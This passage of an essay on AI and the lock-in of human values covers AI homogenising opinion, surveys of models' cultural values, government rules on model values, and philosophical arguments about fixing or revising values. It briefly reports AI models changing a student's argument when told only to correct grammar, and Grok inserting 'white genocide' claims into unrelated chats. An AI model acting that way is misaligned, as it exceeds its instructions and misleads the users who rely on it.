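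The participants chose how heavily to use the AI, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and compared the students' own revisions with revisions by three AI models. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger ones, mostly in the same direction. The models also sometimes altered the argument when told only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and the AI changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

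It is less clear that different models all give the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that they do, even to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply that much of the measured similarity arises because answers to the same request naturally resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests do. They also found that rewording a request reliably made the answers more varied. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish that models lack diversity, but they do not claim to have shown that models are diverse.

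People may also counteract the sameness of AI. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants repeatedly revised one another's stories. AI-only groups lost variety, while groups that included humans kept more of it.

### Whose values models express

Several researchers have given models questions from the World Values Survey or compared the models' advice with the survey's results. Early work suggested that models had Western values. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of five GPT models found that they most resembled people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

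More recent models still give fairly Western advice on personal matters. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three leading models ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, from users in ten countries. Two other models rated the advice on a scale from 1 (family or group first) to 5 (individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers suggest. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers, because all three models treated the Japanese as more traditional than they now say they are.

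The exact figures depend on a rough comparison. For example, Jeripity Venkata judged the advice on arranged marriage against each country's attitudes to divorce, which is a different issue. But Japan shows how a model could hold values still without pushing anyone toward the West. A model that learned about a country from old books and articles might keep advising people according to what their grandparents believed.

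Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, reached a different conclusion about whom models resemble. They questioned 106 models 150,000 times each and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Many also varied less in their answers than the people of any country did. This is partly to be expected, because one model answering repeatedly is more like one person than like a nation. The models also differed from one another. On the study's measure of distance from human answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost three times as high as Doubao 1.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance.

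A model's usual answers also differ from the information it has about other people's values. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 survey questions and measured how far their answers were from those of people in 13 groups defined by country and language, with 0 being a perfect match.

| Model | Question in English, no country named | Told the user's country | Asked to predict how a person there would answer |
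|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Each model gave a single answer, so its score could not reach zero where people disagreed. If half a country says yes and half says no, either answer scores 0.5. Even so, GPT-5.4 came noticeably closer to local opinion when it was asked to predict it. When it was told only where the user lived, it changed some of its answers but came hardly any closer, so it was better at describing other values than at adopting them. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the language of the question can also steer models significantly toward the opinions of a particular country.

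The usual answers of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were about as far from local opinion as those of the three American models. This offers little evidence that a model's country of origin determines how well it reflects the world's values, though the four models may still have disagreed with one another.

### How quickly models change

No widely used model has lasted as long as the shortest consensus described earlier. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, replaced it in ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back for paying customers after complaints, and retired it in February 2026. The model also changed while in use. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the August 2024 version moved opinions by 8.6 points, about 3 points less than the version released seven months later.

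Replacing a model does not by itself break the feedback loop, because each new version can learn from text that its predecessor influenced. It matters more whether developers change the values they train into their models, and some have done so.

In May 2023 Anthropic published a list of principles for its model Claude that drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 it published a much longer document that explains the reasons behind Claude's intended values, says the company expects to revise them, and tells Claude to be wary of making the world less diverse. OpenAI first published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly. A February 2025 revision put more emphasis on users' freedom to explore controversial ideas.

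These documents describe what companies want, which may differ from how their models behave. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have ingrained preferences that resist correction. But one of their main examples is a test in which models repeatedly chose the wrong emoji for a tweet, which reveals little about moral values. They also report that they could shift models' values with better instructions or, in harder cases, further training.

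The ease of changing a model also gives its owner a great deal of power. A company can change the answers millions of people get from its model overnight, or decide never to change them. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and quickly reversed it.

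Competition limits that power, because users who dislike one chatbot can try another. They can also download some models and alter them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a retrained version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that answered political questions the original avoided. But choice helps less if rivals are similar. Jeripity Venkata found almost the same individualist lean in Claude and GPT-5.4, though Gemini's was only about half as strong. Many people never compare models and use the one that comes with their phone or their employer's software.

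### What governments require

China regulates the values of models most directly. Since August 2023, its rules for generative AI have required services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party set out these twelve values in 2012, and they include patriotism and harmony as well as democracy, freedom and equality. The rules also forbid content that undermines state power or the socialist system.

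A technical document of February 2024 turned these requirements into tests. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a bank of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a bank of acceptable ones. The acceptable questions include some about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question.

The United States has a narrower rule. President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers should not build in. But training a separate model for the government is expensive, so the order could also influence the models that companies sell to the public.

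Neutrality in a language model is hard to define. That men and women should have equal rights is a consensus view in Sweden but a contested one in Afghanistan. An official who decides which statements are neutral therefore also decides which values no longer count as controversial.

These rules suggest that models will end up with several separate sets of values, at least in politics. A Chinese chatbot and an American one may give similar advice about careers or marriage, but only the Chinese one must by law support one-party rule. If other governments set their own requirements, people in different countries could come to rely on models that give different answers about democracy but share many assumptions about private life.

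Neither government has fixed its requirements permanently. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 directed agencies to protect civil rights and advance equity. Trump revoked it in January 2025 and six months later issued his own order, which a future president could revoke just as easily. China's rules are closer to lock-in because they cover all public services and voters cannot remove the government behind them. But they tie models to whatever the Party currently teaches, much as the imperial examinations did officials to whichever version of Confucianism the court approved.

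## Protecting present values or leaving them open to change

Anyone who can choose an AI system's values could use it to protect what people believe today, or leave later generations free to believe something else. The main argument for leaving them free is that confident societies have often been morally wrong, while the main argument for protection is that whatever replaces today's values may be worse.

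### From past error to present error

The philosopher Evan Williams argued in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that Western societies, and America in particular, are probably taking part in a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He uses the term for a serious, large-scale wrong for which many members of a society share responsibility.

Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every earlier society oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or birth, fought unnecessary wars, or tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had given up human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious,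 and he thinks it is naive to assume that his generation is so special.

Williams's other argument does not rely on history. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that legal abortion is not a catastrophe, and equally sure about prisons, the neglect of world poverty and 12 other matters. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent, so at least one is probably wrong. The result depends on how the possible mistakes are related. If at most one judgement could be wrong, the chance of a mistake would rise from 54 to 75 per cent. If the judgements were either all right or all wrong, it would be only 5 per cent.

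One weakness of the inductive argument is that people judge the past by their own values. Even if values changed without any direction, every generation would still find its ancestors wrong. The historical record alone therefore cannot show that earlier societies missed a moral truth, and Williams simply assumes that such truths exist. But directionless change would not support protecting present values either, since it would give no reason to think that they are right.

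One could also reply that our ancestors went wrong because they lacked facts we now have. According to *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead’s writing on Bayesian Ethics*, Beckstead, a philosopher, answers that people reach moral judgements emotionally and justify them afterwards, so new information may change little. We may also still be missing relevant facts, or have failed to absorb the ones we have. A lack of facts explains witch trials, which depended on a false belief about magic, better than it explains slavery, which people condemned without any new science.

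Even if both of Williams's arguments succeed, they show that some present values are wrong, not that each one probably is. On his figures, permanently fixing one of the 15 judgements carries a 5 per cent risk of entrenching a catastrophe, and fixing all of them carries a 54 per cent risk. The case for openness to change is therefore much stronger for a whole way of life than for a single well-examined rule.

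Williams's best example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 in the hope of preventing civil war. It would have permanently denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery, but too few states ratified it. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have turned out to be wrong.

### Change for the worse

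In the Forethought essay that compares history to a roulette wheel, MacAskill writes that failing to lock in one's values "might seem morally reckless", since fascists might one day take over. He adds that a fascist would have the same reason to guard against liberals. This reasoning might therefore lead people of any persuasion to attempt lock-in, but it doesn't establish whose values deserve to be locked in.

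In the 1550s, Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass. Within a few years her half-sister Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass, and she later executed scores of Catholics. Either queen could have said she was protecting the truth. If AI enforcement had become available then, England's permanent religion would have depended on who was on the throne when it arrived. MacAskill also expects that people who seize power over the whole world would be unusually likely to be sadistic or narcissistic, so the people best able to protect their values may have especially bad ones.

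Good values can disappear. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after a new state constitution introduced literacy and property tests. The Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids denying anyone the vote because of race, had not changed. Most European states had abolished torture in criminal trials by the early nineteenth century, and someone in 1850 might well have considered the matter settled, but in the 1930s the Nazi and Soviet police tortured prisoners on a huge scale.

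The broken agreements described earlier do not favour either protecting present values or leaving them open to change. Most people welcome the end of Prohibition and of enforced loyalty to communism, but they disagree about the end of the mixed economy. If support for liberal democracy is breaking up, liberals will regard that as a disaster. In China, Confucian officials at first helped widows remarry but later honoured those who refused, a change most people today would consider a step backwards.

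A simple model shows what evidence would settle the question. Suppose a society's view on some issue is either right or wrong. In each century, people correct a wrong view with probability *a* and abandon a right one with probability *b*. Over a very long time, they will hold the right view for a fraction

a / (a + b)

of the centuries. Locking in today's view is better in the long run only if the chance that it is right is higher than this fraction. If people are three times as likely to correct a mistake as to make one, the fraction is 75 per cent. It would then make sense to lock in a view that is 95 per cent likely to be right, but not one that is 60 per cent likely.

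The history of failed consensuses is evidence about how often views change, which depends on the sizes of *a* and *b*. But the choice between protection and openness depends on their ratio, and that history provides very little evidence about it. The claim that a consensus would have changed is therefore much weaker than the claim that it would have improved. The stated confidence of 95 per cent is also open to doubt, because past societies were just as confident.

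Williams does not think change is good in itself, because a society that changed its practices at random would be as likely to make them worse as better. He wants faster progress in ethics and science, so that people can recognise their mistakes, and a society rich and flexible enough to correct them. If Americans decided to stop eating animals, for example, half a million meat workers would need new jobs. He would consider large sacrifices for this purpose, including less privacy, but admits that later generations might need to reverse those measures too.

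### Hanson's worry about cultural drift

Robin Hanson has a different reason to doubt that change will be an improvement. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that humanity has broken the process that used to produce good cultures. Societies once varied widely, and those with harmful customs tended to shrink, starve or lose wars. He thinks hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have since given way to a few hundred national ones and then to a single elite culture. Peace and wealth now keep harmful customs from dying out, while activists change norms quickly for reasons that have little to do with a society's survival.

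Hanson sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom of cultural drift. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by a blogger who interviewed him, he predicts that population will fall, innovation will stop in about 50 to 100 years, and after several centuries the descendants of closed, high-fertility groups such as the Amish will build a new civilisation. The blogger accepts much of Hanson's diagnosis but considers the prediction about innovation the weakest part of his argument. That prediction relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, and Charles Jones, the economist whose paper Hanson cites, says his results are not a forecast. The anthropologist Robert Boyd thinks universities and laboratories have made innovation less dependent on population size.

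Hanson agreed that cheap AI workers could keep innovation going, but doubted that they would arrive in time. Recent progress in AI makes that doubt hard to defend. Jackson and Medvedev's finding that national values have moved apart is evidence against a single world culture, though weaker evidence if Hanson means only a culture shared by elites.

Even if Hanson is right, his argument does not support protecting present values. He thinks they are causing the decline, so locking them in would make it worse. The economist Nathan Nunn describes a related drawback of stability. Relying on tradition can be sensible, but traditions change slowly and may no longer suit people once their circumstances change. Hanson's standard is also controversial, because it counts a culture as adaptive if it survives and spreads, which a cruel culture can do as well as a kind one.

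Some of his remedies would be forms of lock-in. In *Nature, Culture, Or Law?*, he considers moving culture in a more adaptive direction and then making it "much more reluctant to change afterward". He also considers a ruler who would be hard to remove, and a government that uses betting markets to choose policies for some sacred long-term goal, such as settling ten million people in space. In *The End of Culture*, he prefers deliberate steering of culture to accidental change. All these plans would leave many customs open to change but fix survival, or a proxy for it, as the standard for judging those customs.

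### Fixing only a few rights

One compromise is to use AI to enforce only a few basic rights, such as freedom from slavery and torture, and leave everything else open to change. Germany's 1949 constitution is a similar legal attempt. It forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy.

Even a short list of protected values can decide many questions. In 1975 Germany's Constitutional Court relied partly on human dignity when it struck down a law that allowed abortion in the first 12 weeks of pregnancy. MacAskill worries that a world's commitment to only minimal moral norms could likewise grow into a much more thorough lock-in.

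Anyone protecting basic rights must also decide who has them. Williams lists this among the questions on which a society could be catastrophically wrong in more than one direction. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, Americans have tolerated about a million killings a year. If consciousness is what matters, and pigs have even a hundredth as much of it as humans, killing a hundred million pigs a year could be a catastrophe. A permanent ban on slavery would lock in an answer to whether anyone may own a conscious AI system, perhaps without its writers noticing.

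Locking in procedures instead of rights shifts the difficulty to deciding who can take part. A permanent guarantee of one vote per person, which might look neutral today, would hand elections to whoever made the most copies if digital people could vote and copy themselves. If digital people could not vote, the guarantee would exclude them forever.

### Rules that expire

Williams recommends sunset clauses, which end a law automatically unless people who have lived under it choose to renew it. He contrasts them with Prohibition. Congress could have proposed an amendment that merely allowed it to control alcohol, but it wrote the ban itself into the Constitution, which bound later politicians who would know far more about the ban's effects. An AI system could follow a sunset clause by enforcing a rule for 20 years and then stopping unless people renewed its instructions.

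Ordinary sunset clauses have a mixed record. The US ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress did not renew it. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Expiry threatens good rules as well as bad ones. If a protection against torture needed renewal every 20 years and had a 90 per cent chance of being renewed each time, it would have only a 66 per cent chance of lasting a century.

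The larger problem with AI enforcement is that the rule may shape the people who vote on it. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" describes rulers who use each term in power to secure a longer one. An expiry date would not stop them if they control the renewal. Voters could also renew a rule forever without any pressure if an earlier generation had designed them to share its norms. A sunset clause can keep values open only if other protections keep voters independent and elections fair, and ensure that the AI system stops enforcing the rule when it expires. Those protections could not safely expire.

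### Reflecting before permanent choices

MacAskill's proposal for a long period of reflection would postpone permanent choices instead of limiting them. This fits Williams's advice, because a society needs time to find its mistakes. Ordinary reforms could continue, since only irreversible steps would have to wait.

However, several irreversible steps may become possible soon after AGI. Whoever first settles other star systems might keep them forever. MacAskill thinks social pressure could lead people who can edit their own minds to make their hatred of some view permanent, and they would then be unable to learn from the reflection. A real pause would therefore have to restrict space settlement and some of the ways people edit their own minds.

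Someone would have to enforce those restrictions, which is why Hanson fears that the reflection itself would lead to lock-in. In the online discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one reader attributes the disagreement to values, because Hanson does not want the future to go well by present human standards. That may explain why he objects less than others to unguided competition, but it does not answer his point about power. A period of reflection would at least lock in its ban on irreversible choices until someone had the authority to end it. It would probably also favour whoever was in power when it began and the people whose arguments they were willing to hear.

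### AI that follows changing norms

AI could also be designed to keep up with human values as they change. An early attempt was ProgressGym, a 2024 research project led by Tianyi Qiu, who later worked on *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. His team trained language models on texts from nine centuries, so that each model reflected the writing of its period. Researchers could then test whether an alignment method followed changes in values from one century to the next, predicted later changes, and accounted for how AI and people influence each other.

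A system that predicts future values from past trends assumes that those trends are good. One trained on European writing up to 1910 might have predicted that torture would keep declining. That prediction would have been badly wrong for the 1930s, but it would still have been better moral advice than following the governments of the time.

In July 2026 Tomašev and colleagues proposed a remedy for the pull that personal assistants exert toward their users' past values. Their adaptive assistant relaxes this pull when its user falls out of step with the values that would serve a person best in society at the time. If the user stays at a distance e from those values, the pull settles at

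α = α₀ / (1 + ηe²/ρ).

Here α₀ is the normal pull, η is how strongly the assistant reacts to the distance, and ρ is how quickly the pull recovers. When ηe² equals ρ, the pull falls by half. In a simulated social upheaval, users with a fixed assistant stayed stuck in their old values, while those with an adaptive one caught up. The assistant also had to update its model of the user faster, because otherwise it pulled the user back towards their old values afterwards.

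Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot determine whether society is moving in a good direction, and that a stronger attachment to old values might protect people while human rights were eroding. If a German liberal had had an adaptive assistant in 1933, it would have detected a growing distance between him and society as the country turned Nazi, and weakened its support for his liberal values just when he most needed it. The method would therefore lock in the assumption that people should adapt to their society, even though it would not lock in any particular value.

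Developers could add a few fixed principles to prevent this. In an extension of the model, two groups live in circumstances that favour opposite values, and every assistant also pulls its user toward the same neutral constitution. If that pull is as strong as people's tendency to learn from their own circumstances, the groups end up half as far apart as they otherwise would, even if they never talk to each other. The gap stays that small for as long as the constitution remains in place. Principles meant only to block the worst changes could therefore also narrow the differences from which better values might come.
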